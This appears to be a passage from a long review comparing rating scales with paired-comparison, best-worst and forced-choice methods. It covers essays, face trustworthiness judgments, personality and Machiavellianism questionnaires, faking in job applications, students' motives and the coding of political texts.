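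Some of those studies compared the scores with other measures of the same ability. The scores correlated positively, and often highly, with marks from rubrics, but their correlations with established tests of mathematical understanding were generally modest. Jones and Inglis note that the established tests often performed poorly themselves. That may well explain the modest correlations, although they could also occur if the two methods measured different things.

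Other studies checked whether the scores reflected anything they were not meant to measure. When secondary pupils answered mathematics questions in prose, their numeracy predicted their comparison scores but their writing skill did not. Among primary pupils, both predicted the scores, so the judges were partly rewarding good writing when they were meant to be judging mathematics. Jones and Inglis accept that researchers may need to correct for this.

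They also compared different groups of judges. People who had not studied mathematics since age 16 judged mathematical work unreliably, and their scores correlated only modestly with those of research mathematicians. Fellow students agreed more closely with the experts. This is good evidence that the experts were responding to mathematical content that outsiders could not see, and it partly answers the complaint that anybody can produce a plausible scale.

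Jones and Inglis asked the expert judges of one mathematics exam for their reasons. The judges said that originality and formal notation had counted in a script's favour, and that errors and untidy presentation had counted against it. Untidiness is not a lack of mathematical ability, and a rubric could have excluded it. Sickinger, Pill and Brunfaut, who studied comparative judgement of young language learners' writing, note that there is still little research on what judges base their choices on.

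One of Kelly and colleagues' examples still holds despite the reply. In the chemistry study mentioned above, pupils and teachers separately compared pupils' accounts of an experiment. The pupils favoured accurate recall of facts, while the teachers favoured scientific explanation. Both groups produced highly reliable scales, with coefficients of .89 for the pupils and .87 for the teachers, so the coefficients did not reveal that the two groups were measuring different things. The teachers' scale is the easy choice here, because teachers know what the lesson was meant to teach.

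## Rating how trustworthy faces look

People form an impression of a stranger's character within seconds of seeing their face, and these impressions predict pay, election results and criminal sentences. To study them, psychologists need a score for how trustworthy each face looks. They usually ask people to rate photographs from 1 to 9 and average the ratings.

People's judgments are the evidence that such a score is a valid measure of how trustworthy a face looks to them. A researcher who wants to know whether the person can be trusted also has to check those judgments against what the person does. Most tests of ratings against paired comparisons have been about appearance.

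### Two formats on the same faces

*Best-worst scaling improves measurement of first impressions* (Burton et al., 2019) reports three online experiments comparing rating scales with best–worst scaling. In the first, 389 people rated the attractiveness of 30 men's faces once each on a scale from 1 to 9. They also picked the most and least attractive face in each of 30 sets of five, with each face appearing five times.

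The two sets of scores correlated .99 when averaged over everyone, so a researcher who wanted only the average attractiveness of each face could have used either format.

The formats differed more for individuals. At the end of the session, each person ranked the faces within six groups of three by attractiveness, and Burton and colleagues checked whether that person's earlier best–worst scores or ratings predicted the order better. The best–worst scores did for all six groups. The published fit statistics imply that the order a person chose typically had a probability of 31% when predicted from best–worst scores and 27% when predicted from ratings. Guessing among the six possible orders would give 17%.

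This test may favour best–worst scaling, because ordering three faces is more like picking from a set of five than like giving a face a number. Burton and colleagues note in a footnote that people also compared the same faces in pairs, for a separate study, right after the best–worst task, which gave them more practice at choosing between faces.

The statistical model may also have disadvantaged ratings, because it used a single coefficient for all 389 people. Someone who rated three faces 4, 5 and 6 therefore counted as having weaker preferences than someone who rated them 1, 5 and 9, although both ranked them the same way. Adjusting each person's ratings for spread, as Benton and Gallacher did with examiners' marks, might have narrowed the gap.

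### Asking again a few days later

The other two experiments avoided the ranking problem by comparing each format with itself. In the second, 332 people judged how distinctive the same 30 faces were, then repeated the task five or six days later. Half of the people used ratings and half used best–worst scaling. Burton and colleagues chose distinctiveness because ratings of it tend to be unreliable, which left room for improvement. A person's two sets of scores correlated .66 on average with best–worst scaling and .53 with ratings. The best–worst sets were different in the second session, so people could not repeat the choices they remembered.

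The third experiment measured how trustworthy 31 faces looked. The photographs came from an internet image search and varied in lighting, camera angle and expression. About 200 people judged the faces twice, roughly four days apart. The best–worst group saw 31 sets of six faces, arranged so that every pair appeared together exactly once. Individual consistency was .76 with best–worst scaling and .63 with ratings, while the average scores from the two formats correlated at .98.

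A person's best–worst scores for trustworthiness were clearly more repeatable than their ratings, but the faces' average positions were almost the same in the two groups.

### Why averages gain less than individuals

A person's score for a face has three parts: the impression that people share (for example, that a smiling face looks more trustworthy), the person's own lasting taste, and noise. A better rating format reduces the noise, which includes lapses of attention and drift in how the person uses the scale.

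When the same person judges the faces twice, shared impression and taste both persist, and only noise lowers the correlation:

one person's consistency = (shared + taste) / (shared + taste + noise)

Here each term is a variance. When a researcher averages over n people, their different tastes partly cancel out too, so taste counts as error along with noise:

reliability of the average = shared / [shared + (taste + noise) / n]

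The format matters less in large groups because of the division by n. Suppose shared impression and taste each have a variance of 1, and noise has a variance of 1 with ratings but 0.5 with best–worst scaling. The table compares predictions from these invented values with Burton and colleagues' results for trustworthiness. They measured the reliability of averages with Cronbach's alpha, which estimates how well one group's averages would correlate with those of another group of the same size.

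| | Ratings, predicted | Best–worst, predicted | Ratings, observed | Best–worst, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person, judging twice | .67 | .80 | .63 | .76 |
| Average of 8 people | .80 | .84 | .78 | .82 |
| Average of 20 people | .91 | .93 | .90 | .92 |
| Average of 50 people | .96 | .97 | .96 | .97 |

Halving the noise raises an individual's consistency by .13 but the reliability of a fifty-person average by only .01. A researcher who wants averages can also make them more reliable by recruiting more people. In the trustworthiness experiment, forty people using ratings produced averages about as reliable (.948) as thirty people using best–worst scaling (.951).

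Williams and Garrido (2026), in *Dyadic person similarity predicts similarity in face judgements*, describe the agreement between any two people judging the same faces as typically low to moderate. Recruiting more people does not help a researcher learn why one particular person distrusts faces that others like. Best–worst scaling is most useful for studying these differences because it reduces the noise in each person's scores without averaging away individual differences.

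### Children, and a case where ratings did better

Children are harder to recruit than online workers, and they tend to use the ends of a rating scale. *Beyond Likert ratings* (Burton, Burton and colleagues, 2021) therefore compared ratings with choices of the most and least trustworthy face. It tested 73 children aged five and six and 72 adults, most of the adults being young women studying psychology. Everyone played a game in which they helped Zeb the Alien learn about trustworthiness, which the experimenters defined as being honest, keeping promises and keeping secrets. Half of each age group rated 30 men's faces on a five-point scale with a label for every point and pictures of cups that grew from small to large. The other half made their choices from each of 30 sets of five faces. The children did the task again the next day, and the adults one to eleven days later.

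In both age groups, individuals were significantly more consistent with best–worst scaling. The averages gave a mixed result:

| Reliability of the average of 35 people | Best–worst scaling | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Children | .88 | .81 |
| Adults | .95 | .98 |

By the Spearman–Brown formula, about 60 children would have to use the rating scale to match the reliability of .88 that 35 children reached with best–worst scaling. Needing fewer children is a substantial advantage for researchers who recruit through schools, although the difference between the children's reliability coefficients for the two methods was not statistically significant.

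Among adults, ratings gave more reliable averages than best–worst scaling. Burton and colleagues call this difference significant, but the threshold they print, p < .25, is probably a misprint, so the coefficients are a better guide. Each person's best–worst scores were less noisy, which should have made the averages more reliable too, so something else must have differed between the groups. Each group had only about 35 adults, so the people in the rating group may by chance have had more similar tastes. The rating scale also had a label at every point, which may have helped adults to use it in the same way, whereas the 2019 scales had labels only at the ends.

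The order and grouping of the faces are another possible cause. Everyone who rated the faces saw them in the same order, and everyone who used best–worst scaling saw the same sets. If a face follows a sinister one, all the raters may give it a slightly higher number. If it shares its sets with very honest-looking faces, few people will pick it as the most trustworthy. Cronbach's alpha counts these shared distortions as agreement, so both adult coefficients may be too high, possibly by different amounts. In 2019 the team used a safer design, in which the best–worst sets varied from person to person.

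The two papers share three authors, and no independent team seems to have repeated the test on trustworthy-looking faces since. The evidence that best–worst scaling makes individuals more consistent is fairly good, because it comes from four groups of people and two traits. It is less clear whether the method improves averages for adults.

### More looks at each face

In all these experiments, people saw each face five or six times in the best–worst format but rated it only once. Some of the gain in consistency may therefore come from seeing each face more often, just as some of comparative judgement's advantage over marking came from having more judges.

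The Spearman–Brown formula roughly predicts how much a second rating would improve consistency. For trustworthiness in 2019, rating every face twice should raise individual consistency from .63 to 2 × .63 / 1.63 = .77, about the same as the .76 for best–worst scaling. For distinctiveness, two ratings should give .69, compared with .66 for best–worst scaling. Rating 31 faces twice takes 62 responses, the same number as 31 best–worst sets with two picks each. With the same number of responses, the two formats might be equally consistent.

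This estimate probably makes ratings look better than they are. The formula treats the second rating as independent of the first, but someone who gave a face a 6 five minutes ago may remember it, or still be in the same suspicious mood. A second rating on the same day would then remove less noise than the formula assumes. Testing this would require a group that rated each face several times, which neither Burton study had.

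*Why rate when you could compare?* (Clark, Howard and colleagues, 2018) provides a partial test with bodies instead of faces. Fifty-six students saw photographs of 82 men with their heads blurred. They rated how strong each man looked from 1 to 7, and also said which of two men looked stronger. Each man appeared once in the ratings and twice in the pairs. The criteria were each man's grip strength, measured with a hand dynamometer, and an index of body size that combined his height, weight and limb measurements. Unlike the ranking task in the first Burton experiment, these measurements did not resemble either ratings or paired comparisons.

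Clark and colleagues scored the pairs with the Elo formula, which chess federations use to update players' ratings after each game. Elo scores depend on the order of the games, which makes sense for players who improve but not for photographs, so they averaged the scores over 100 random orders. The averaged scores correlated above .999 with Bradley–Terry scores.

| Method | Raters | Views of each man | Correlation with grip strength | Correlation with body size |
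|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 56 | 56 | .40 | .60 |
| Paired comparisons | 56 | 112 | .44 | .65 |
| Paired comparisons | 28 | 56 | .41 | .60 |

The two formats predicted strength equally well when each man was viewed equally often in both. Clark and colleagues concluded that researchers who use pairs might need only half as many participants, but each participant who judged pairs saw every man twice, so half as many participants provided the same number of views. With all the raters included, pairs had only a small advantage, though an online sample of 96 people showed a difference in the same direction (.43 against .38 for grip, .62 against .61 for body size).

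Paired comparisons still made better use of the students' time. Each task took 82 responses, and each screen appeared for two seconds before the question. The students then needed 0.64 seconds to choose between two men and 1.00 second to rate one, so they looked at twice as many men in slightly less time. Comparisons were less efficient for essays, because each one meant reading an extra essay. Comparisons are more efficient when raters can take in an item at a glance, but most chatbot conversations are more like essays and take time to read.

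The mix of faces can also affect how well comparisons work. In *Scaling preferences using probabilistic choice models*, Kattner and Gast (2022) asked people which they liked better in every pair of 20 abstract paintings and, in a second experiment, every pair of 20 faces. The Bradley–Terry model fitted the choices between paintings. It did not fit the choices between faces, which included men and women, but a more general model that treated gender as a separate feature did. A single trustworthiness score for a mixed set of faces could have the same problem, though this study measured liking rather than trust. The two Burton experiments with the first set of faces, and the one with children, used only white men's faces.

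### Looking trustworthy and being trustworthy

People can agree closely about how a face looks and still be wrong about the person. In *Men's Sexual Faithfulness Judgments May Contain a Kernel of Truth* (Leivers, Simmons and Rhodes, 2015), about twenty men rated how faithful each of 34 women looked from a photograph of her face. The women had reported in confidence whether they had ever been unfaithful to a partner. The men's average ratings were reliable (alpha = .81) but correlated only −.08 with the women's reported behaviour.

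The same men then saw the women in 17 pairs and picked the one in each pair they thought was more faithful. One woman in each pair had reported no infidelity, and the other had reported at least two instances. The men were right 57% of the time, significantly better than guessing. This seems to be weak evidence that people can detect something by comparing faces that their ratings miss, because the men had already seen and rated every face before they compared them. Leivers and colleagues also tested the two formats differently, as they did not check how often the faithful woman in a pair had received the higher rating.

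The result also depended heavily on the pairs, with the share of men who chose correctly ranging from 29% for one pair to 86% for another. When Leivers and colleagues treated the 17 pairs, rather than the men, as the sample, accuracy was no longer significantly above chance. The result might therefore hold for other men judging these women but not for men judging different women. A new sample of men also scored above chance, but Foo, Loncarevic and colleagues (2019), in *Sexual unfaithfulness can be judged with some accuracy*, later found some accuracy for men's faces and none for women's.

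In *Can people detect the trustworthiness of strangers based on their facial appearance?*, Jaeger, Oud and colleagues (2022) had people play a game with real money. In each round, a player could send 10 Swiss francs to a stranger after seeing a photograph of the stranger's face. The experimenters tripled the money, and the stranger had decided in advance how much of it to give back. Players sent money more often to people who looked trustworthy, and altering a photograph to make someone look more or less trustworthy made players more or less likely to send money. But players were no more likely to send money to people who returned more. Over 31 rounds they earned 257 francs on average. They would have earned 260 by trusting at random and 310 by never trusting anyone. In a second study, 266 students predicted how much the same strangers had returned, and earned more for better predictions.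 Their predictions were unrelated to the actual amounts.

Eleven of the 56 players who saw unaltered faces never sent money, and nine always did. Best–worst scaling cannot record this difference, because everyone must pick a most and a least trustworthy face, however trusting they are. A rating scale can, although a low average may come from either a suspicious rater or one who avoids high numbers. The 2019 Burton paper suggests adding an anchor question, such as whether the rater would lend the person money.

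Foo, Sutherland and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy in Facial Trustworthiness Impressions*, combined the available studies and found a weak correlation (.14) between how trustworthy people looked and how trustworthy they were. They judged this "unlikely to be of practical utility". A better response format would hardly raise the correlation. Random error in ratings multiplies their correlation with behaviour by the square root of their reliability, so if the average ratings behind the .14 had a reliability of .80, removing all the error would raise the correlation only to .14 / √.80 = .16.

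Making judgments more reliable can make them less like the ones people form in everyday life. In *Beyond Reliability in First Impressions Research*, Satchell, Jaeger and colleagues praise the field's shared photograph collections and large replications, but warn that passive judgments of tightly controlled images may reveal little about how people judge each other when they meet.

In *No evidence for an other-race effect in dominance and trustworthy judgements*, Wang, Quinn and colleagues (2024) asked White participants who had grown up in Western Europe and Asian participants who had grown up in East Asia which of two faces looked more trustworthy. On average, about two thirds chose the same face. (If thirty people chose at random, the larger group would average about 57%.) In half the pairs, both photographs showed the same person, and agreement was no lower for those pairs than for pairs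 of different people. When the person was the same, participants must have been responding to differences between the photographs, such as expression or lighting, rather than differences in honesty.

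## Asking people about themselves: Machiavellianism, motives and values

A stranger's face reveals little about their honesty, so psychologists usually measure character by asking people about themselves. Their questionnaires use statements such as "I finish what I start". On a rating scale, people say how much they agree with each statement. In a forced-choice questionnaire, they choose which of two or more statements describes them best. A personality questionnaire has to produce a score for the person who answers it, unlike teachers' comparisons of essays, which score the essays themselves.

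People usually know which answers make them look good. This is a nuisance in an anonymous survey, but in a job application it can decide who gets hired. It is the main reason psychologists turned to forced choice.

### Mach IV and Mach V

The psychologists Richard Christie and Florence Geis studied manipulativeness as a personality trait, which they called Machiavellianism. Christie started with 71 statements, many adapted from Machiavelli's writings, and kept 20 for a questionnaire called Mach IV. Ten express Machiavellian views, for example that it is wise to flatter important people, and ten express the opposite. People rate their agreement with each statement from 1 to 7. The researcher reverses the ratings of the ten opposite statements, sums all twenty ratings and adds 20. Scores therefore range from 40 to 160, and someone who is neutral on every statement scores 100.

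The trouble with Mach IV is that most of the Machiavellian answers look bad. A low score may come from a straightforward person, or from a manipulative one who saw no advantage in admitting it. Christie and Geis therefore built a forced-choice version, Mach V, which consists of twenty groups of three statements. In each group, people mark the statement that is most like them and the one that is least like them. An invented group shows the design:

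- "It pays to flatter people who can help you." (the Machiavellian statement)
- "I put off dull jobs for as long as I can." (its partner)
- "I am loyal to my friends." (the buffer)

The partner makes a person look about as bad as the Machiavellian statement does, but has nothing to do with manipulation. The buffer makes them look much better than either statement or, in some groups of statements, much worse. Most people will say that loyalty is most like them, and must then decide whether flattery or procrastination is least like them. Neither answer looks better, so the wish to look good should not affect the choice.

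| Most like me | Least like me | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Machiavellian statement | Partner | 7 |
| Machiavellian statement | Buffer | 5 |
| Buffer | Partner | 5 |
| Buffer | Machiavellian statement | 3 |
| Partner | Buffer | 3 |
| Partner | Machiavellian statement | 1 |

Respondents get 5 or 7 points for placing the Machiavellian statement above its partner and 1 or 3 for placing it below. Adding 20 to the total gives the same range as Mach IV, 40 to 160.

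Mach V was less reliable than Mach IV. In *Studies in Machiavellianism* (1970), Christie and Geis reported split-half reliabilities that averaged .79 for Mach IV but were in the .60s for Mach V. By the Spearman–Brown formula, a questionnaire with a reliability of .65 would have to be twice as long to reach .79. One likely reason is that each answer depends partly on the statement paired with the Machiavellian one. A manipulative person who also procrastinates badly will lose points in the group above for reasons unrelated to manipulation.

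However, Mach IV's higher reliability may be partly spurious. People who want to look good slant their answers on every item, which makes the answers more consistent and raises the reliability coefficient. If Mach V removes this bias, its reliability should be lower even if it measures Machiavellianism just as well. The coefficients alone cannot show how much of the difference comes from this bias.

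Mach V also failed to prevent deliberate faking. Marks and Lindsay (1966), in *Machiavellian Attitudes*, found that people could move their Mach V scores in a chosen direction once they had a strategy for taking the test. Skinner (1982), in *Personality Correlates of Machiavellianism*, gave ordinary people a detailed description of a highly Machiavellian person and asked them to answer as that person would, which they did consistently and convincingly. Matching statements for attractiveness removes the general pull towards the nicer answer, but people can still tell what the statements are about. In both experiments, though, people had help that a job applicant might not have.

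There is some evidence that Machiavellianism scores capture something real. Marks and Lindsay found that college students' grades depended on Machiavellianism as well as on scholastic ability. They also concluded that Machiavellianism has more than one dimension, and later researchers have distinguished manipulative tactics, a cynical view of human nature and disregard for conventional morality. Someone who expects the worst of everyone but never manipulates anyone can therefore score fairly high in either format. Both questionnaires measure what people say about themselves, not how manipulative a particular text or conversation is.

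### Why everyone gets the same total

Mach V scores only one trait. Most forced-choice questionnaires for employers score several at once, by asking people to choose between statements about different traits. Each choice then adds a point to one trait's score instead of another's.

Suppose a questionnaire has twelve pairs of statements about three traits, and each trait meets each of the others four times. Anna, Ben and Cleo answer it without error, always choosing the statement about the trait they have more of. Their true levels, on a scale from 1 to 10, appear next to their scores:

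| | Conscientious: true level | Sociable: true level | Calm: true level | Conscientious: score | Sociable: score | Calm: score | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 9 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 12 |
| Ben | 4 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 12 |
| Cleo | 7 | 8 | 9 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 |

Anna is far above Ben on all three traits, yet their scores are identical. Cleo is more conscientious than Ben, but she scores 0 on conscientiousness and he scores 8, because she is even more sociable and calm than she is conscientious. An employer who used these scores to hire for conscientiousness would choose Ben over Cleo.

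Psychologists call such scores ipsative, from the Latin *ipse*, "self", because they compare a person's traits only with that person's other traits. Cleo can learn from them that calmness is her strongest trait, but not whether she is calmer than Ben, who could be much less calm and still get the same calmness score.

The fixed total also distorts any statistics that researchers calculate from the scores. Because everyone has the same total, the covariances of the trait scores with any outside measure must sum to zero. If the three scores have equal spreads and conscientiousness correlates .20 with job performance, the correlations for sociability and calmness must add to −.20. One or both of those traits will appear to harm performance even if neither does. The traits must also appear to conflict with each other. If their scores have equal spreads, the average correlation between k traits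 is −1/(k − 1), which is −.50 for three traits and −.25 for five.

Some questionnaires leave the total partly free to vary, for instance by including statements that count towards no trait. Psychologists call these quasi-ipsative.

### Thurstonian item response theory

Anna Brown and Alberto Maydeu-Olivares proposed a statistical solution in 2011. They argued that counting points caused the problem, and that a better model of how people choose could recover their absolute trait levels from the same answers. Their model is a form of item response theory, a family of models that give the probability of each answer from the person's trait levels and the properties of the items. They called it Thurstonian because they assumed, like Thurstone, that people choose whichever item appeals to them more at that moment.

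What Brown and Maydeu-Olivares added is an account of where the appeal comes from:

appeal of a statement = base appeal + loading × person's trait level + chance

The loading expresses how strongly the statement depends on the trait. "I finish what I start" has a positive loading on conscientiousness, and "I leave things half done" has a negative one. When statement 1 concerns trait A and statement 2 concerns trait B, the probability of choosing statement 1 is

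Φ[(difference in base appeal + loading 1 × trait A − loading 2 × trait B) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²)]

σ₁ and σ₂ are the spreads of the chance parts, and Φ turns a normal score into a probability. If a group has three or more statements, the analyst splits each person's ranking into pairs, and the model allows for the dependence between pairs from the same group. Software estimates the loadings from everyone's choices, then finds the trait levels that best explain each person's answers.

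Whether this recovers absolute levels depends on the loadings. Imagine that Anna is one standard deviation above average on two traits, conscientiousness and calmness, and that Ben is one below average on both. Let every statement have the same base appeal and a chance spread of 1. The table gives the probability that each chooses the first statement:

| Loadings of the two statements | Anna | Ben |
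|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 and 0.5 | 64% | 36% |
| 1 and −1 | 92% | 8% |

When two statements have equal positive loadings, the choice between them depends only on the difference between the traits, so Anna and Ben are as hard to tell apart as they were when the researcher counted points. Unequal loadings help a little. Opposite loadings help a lot, because subtracting a negative number turns the difference into a sum. With opposite loadings, Anna will nearly always choose "I finish what I start" over "I panic under pressure", and Ben will nearly always do the reverse.

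Simulations confirm this. Researchers simulate respondents with known trait levels, generate their answers and check whether the model recovers those levels. Frick's doctoral thesis describes simulations in which the estimates stayed ipsative when every statement loaded positively, but were sound when some loaded negatively, even if the questionnaire was poorly designed in other ways.

The pairs that reveal most about a person's overall level are also the easiest to fake. For example, any job applicant can see that finishing things is a better answer than panicking. Bürkner, Schulte and Holling (2019), in *On the Statistical and Practical Limitations of Thurstonian IRT Models*, concluded that two statements can be about equally attractive only if their loadings have the same sign. When they simulated questionnaires that met this condition and measured up to five traits, the Thurstonian IRT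 model did not estimate people's traits, or the correlations between traits, accurately enough. The scores also remained partly ipsative, and changing the estimation method did not help.

Several earlier studies had suggested that the problem disappears when a questionnaire measures many traits. There is some logic to this, because with equal positive loadings, only the person's average across all the traits cannot be recovered from the choices. If the traits are unrelated, a person's high and low levels mostly cancel out, so averages over thirty traits hardly differ between people and little is lost by not knowing them.

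But desirable traits tend to go together. Even with no random error at all, a trait score that leaves out the person's average can correlate with the true trait level only up to a limit:

| Correlation between traits | 5 traits | 30 traits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | .89 | .98 |
| .30 | .75 | .82 |

The limit is √(1 − V), where V is the variance of people's averages across traits when each trait has a variance of 1. If the traits correlate .30, V cannot fall below .30, no matter how many traits the questionnaire measures. Schulte and colleagues (2020) ran simulations that varied the number of traits, their correlations, the loadings and the sample size. The Thurstonian model did well under ideal conditions, but its scores were too unreliable in most realistic ones. When the loadings had the same sign, the scores stayed partly ipsative even with very large numbers of traits.

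Brown and Maydeu-Olivares were therefore right that the scoring causes much of the problem, but better scoring works well only if the answers contain enough information about levels. Researchers have simulated a compromise that adds some ordinary rating items to the forced choices. These items can supply the missing information about levels, and because their statements are neither flattering nor unflattering, they give applicants little reason to fake.

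### Faking in job applications

Researchers usually measure faking by comparing the scores of people who answered honestly with those of people who had a reason to look good or were told to. They express the rise in standard deviations. If scores rise by 0.75, the average faker scores higher than 77% of honest respondents.

A fair test also needs matched questionnaires. If one study gives a forced-choice questionnaire to applicants for sales jobs and another gives a rating scale to soldiers, the results may differ because of the job, the people or the traits measured. The meta-analysis in *Comparing Forced-Choice and Single-Stimulus Personality Scores on a Level Playing Field* (Speer, Wegmeyer and colleagues, 2023) therefore includes only studies that used matched versions in the two formats.

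| Rise in scores under faking, in standard deviations | Forced choice | Rating scales |
|---|---|---|
| All traits | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| Traits desirable in the context | 0.61 | 0.99 |

Forced choice reduced the inflation by almost half. On the traits that suited the situation, the average faker still scored higher than about 73% of honest respondents, compared with 84% on rating scales.

The larger rise on desirable traits shows a weakness in matching statements by attractiveness. Two statements that are equally attractive in general may not be equally attractive to someone applying to be an accountant, who will choose the careful statement over the sociable one. An earlier meta-analysis, *Does Forcing Reduce Faking?* (Cao and Drasgow, 2019), also found more inflation on traits that mattered for the job. Cao and Drasgow concluded that forced-choice scales resisted faking when people picked only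 one statement. For the most-and-least format, which Mach V uses, they called for more studies comparing applicants with people already in the job. The overall evidence favoured mixing traits within a group of statements, but this did not hold for every trait or when they excluded large samples.

Martínez and Salgado (2021), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Faking Resistance of Forced-Choice Personality Inventories*, found that faking raised conscientiousness scores by 0.49 standard deviations in quasi-ipsative forced-choice questionnaires and by 1.27 in fully ipsative ones. The second figure is higher than any Speer and colleagues found for rating scales, though the two meta-analyses covered different studies and may have corrected their figures differently. In a fully ipsative questionnaire, an applicant who wants to appear conscientious can take points from all the other traits at once, which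 might explain part of the rise.

Martínez and Salgado also found less faking among real applicants than in experiments, where experimenters tell students to fake, and suggest that faking may be partly a laboratory phenomenon. Applicants have reasons not to fake, such as the risk that an interviewer will ask for examples.

### Predicting job performance

Inflated scores can be just as valid. If every applicant added ten points, the ranking would stay the same and the employer would hire the same people. Faking does damage when some people exaggerate more than others, because the scores then partly reflect willingness to exaggerate or skill at it. The employer therefore needs to know how well the scores predict job performance.

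Speer and colleagues found that the matched versions predicted such outcomes about equally well overall, but that forced choice predicted them better when people were faking. This would be expected if forced choice does little except limit faking. Employers therefore have a reason to use the format, but researchers running anonymous surveys have hardly any.

Martínez, Lado and colleagues (2025), in *A Meta-analysis of the Relationship between Cognitive Intelligence and the Big Five*, favour quasi-ipsative questionnaires. They note that rating-scale measures of the Big Five, the five broad traits in the most widely used model of personality, predict job performance only weakly, and they cite research in which quasi-ipsative questionnaires predicted it better. This advantage may be specific to quasi-ipsative designs, in which case Speer and colleagues' overall average would hide it. But comparisons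 between separate sets of studies mix the effect of the format with differences in jobs, samples and questionnaires, so the matched evidence deserves more weight.

The two formats also ranked people somewhat differently. Forced-choice and rating scores correlated .73 when people answered both honestly, and .59 when they faked the forced-choice version. So an employer who switched formats would hire some different people even if nobody faked.

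*Faking on personality assessments in high-stakes settings* (Dunlop, Xia and Anglim, 2025) reviews the evidence and concludes that faking makes rating scales less valid, but that their scores still predict outcomes to a meaningful degree. The countermeasures it considers include forced choice, warnings to applicants, more neutral wording and game-based tests.

### Values that nearly everyone supports

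Rating scales can fail even when nobody is faking. Many people who are asked how important free elections, fair courts and a free press are will give all three the top score. They may be answering carelessly or they may mean it, but either way the ratings cannot show which value they would put first. Survey researchers call such uniform answers straightlining, or nondifferentiation.

*Scaled Paired Comparisons as an Alternative to Ratings and Rankings* (2025) reports a survey experiment that compared two ways of asking people about the values of liberal democracy. One used rating scales modelled on those of the European Social Survey, a large recurring survey of attitudes across Europe. The other asked people to weigh the values against each other in pairs, on a graded scale. The question stems were the same in both, so differences in the results could not be due to how the values were worded.

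When the list of values is long, the method has each respondent compare only some of the pairs. If different respondents get different subsets, the survey can still cover every pair. Each person's scores become less certain, though, so this approach is better for describing a group than an individual.

The paired comparisons took longer than the ratings but gave more reliable measures with higher construct validity. This makes a good case for using paired comparisons to measure values that almost everyone supports, although the study was exploratory and covered only one set of values. As with essays and faces, the extra time complicates the result, because using the same time to ask several rating questions about each value might close some of the gap in reliability. But extra rating questions would not help much with people who answer "very important" to all of them.

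Like other paired comparisons, these do not show absolute levels, so a researcher who wants to know whether support for democracy is falling needs ratings, or at least a few alongside the pairs.

### Students' motives

In *Ordering motivation and Likert scale ratings*, a study at HSE University in Moscow, Tyumeneva, Sudorgina and colleagues (2022) asked students why they had attended classes in the previous week. Nine statements covered three motives: interest in learning, external pressure (such as avoiding trouble with exams) and amotivation, which means attending out of habit or without seeing the point. Students compared each statement with the six about other motives, 27 pairs in all, and could answer "equally" if they could not choose. They then rated the same nine statements from 1 to 5.

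The researchers analysed the answers of 247 students, after removing five who had said they were at least as old as their mothers. They found that 8% of the sets of three statements, one for each motive, were intransitive, for example when a student put interest above pressure, pressure above habit and habit above interest. The answers of 32% of the students included at least one such set.

The ratings agreed closely with the comparisons. When a student's choices produced an order of motives, the ratings failed to match it in only 3.8% of cases. Students with different patterns of choices could give the same ratings, however. A student whose totals for the three motives were 15, 13 and 11 might have had a clear hierarchy, called two motives equal, or made choices that went in a circle. Students who answered "equally" more often tended to give the motives closer ratings (a correlation of −.53),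 but no particular gap between ratings identified them.

HSE University's announcement, *In Assessing Motivation, Rating Scales Are Far from the Best Choice*, goes further and claims that pairwise comparisons "work better" and that about 40% of respondents cannot order their motives consistently. The experiment does not show that comparisons work better in the usual sense, because it did not test which format was more reliable or better predicted the students' behavior. The advantage it found is that comparisons can expose inconsistency that ratings hide.

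The 40% seems to come from an earlier experiment by Tyumeneva and Vergeles (2021), in *Transitivity Violations Undermine Rating Scales in Motivation Research*. Of 250 students, 152 made no intransitive choices, and only 5% of all sets were intransitive, compared with the 25% expected from random answers. Most of the students who contradicted themselves did so in only one to three of 27 sets, which is a weak basis for calling them unable to order their motives.

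Ordinary slips could account for many of these cases. As a check, Tyumeneva and colleagues had the students in the 2022 study compare themselves, their mother and their best friend by age, height and weight. These have a true order, yet 2.6% of the answers were intransitive. The total of 2,223 sets implies that each student's choices about motives formed nine sets. If every student slipped on 2.6% of sets, 21% would produce at least one intransitive set by accident, compared with the 32% observed. Slips probably cluster in careless students, which would lower the 21%, but clearly not everyone in the 32% has circular motives.

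Some of the remaining inconsistency came from how students read the statements. When the researchers asked them to sort the nine statements into the three motives, 38% put at least one under a motive other than the one intended. These students were more likely to make intransitive choices or to call motives equal. If a student reads "I have no choice" as aimlessness when the questionnaire's designers meant external pressure, both formats will produce a wrong score for pressure, and the misreading will not be visible in the student's ratings.

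## Scoring texts for negativity, fear and sentiment

Political scientists often need to score what a text expresses, such as how harshly a campaign ad attacks a candidate or how much fear a survey answer about immigration shows. Faking is not a concern, because the raters judge other people's words. But a project may involve thousands of texts, more than experts have time to read, so researchers have turned to online workers and, more recently, to language models.

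### Online workers as raters

*A Pairwise Comparison Framework for Fast, Flexible, and Reliable Human Coding* (Carlson and Montgomery, 2017) presents a method in which online workers compare political texts in pairs. The paper validates the method on ads for US Senate candidates and State Department reports on human rights. For the ads, workers read the text of two television ads from the 2008 elections and picked the one that was more negative, or less positive, about the candidates it mentioned.

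Unlike most judges of essays, these workers got training and detailed rules. For example, an attack on a candidate's character generally counted as more negative than an attack on their record. The rules also told workers to set aside their own politics and pick the ad that other coders would recognise as more negative. This probably raises agreement, but it slightly changes the question from how negative an ad seems to the worker to how negative it would seem to most people.

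*Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (Licht, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) reused the data, which cover 935 ads and 9,489 pairs. That is about ten comparisons per ad, the ratio that Kinnear and colleagues recommend. The resulting scores correlated .85 with ratings that experts gave the ads one at a time. Workers also compared 6,489 pairs drawn from 334 survey answers about immigration, picking the answer that expressed more fear or worry, and those scores correlated .77 with expert ratings. Comparisons by trained workers can therefore replace much of the experts' work. The correlations don't show whether comparing texts is better than rating them one at a time, because the workers and the experts also differed in expertise.

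Kiritchenko and Mohammad ran a cleaner test, with the same kind of rater for both formats and 64,140 answers in each. Best–worst scaling gave the more reliable scores.

Although the two formats collected the same number of answers, the best–worst format took more effort. Workers had to read four terms and make two picks for each answer, so they saw each term 80 times in that format and 20 times in the ratings. For longer texts such as campaign ads or essays, the extra reading would be expensive, and a researcher with a fixed budget might do better to buy more ratings.

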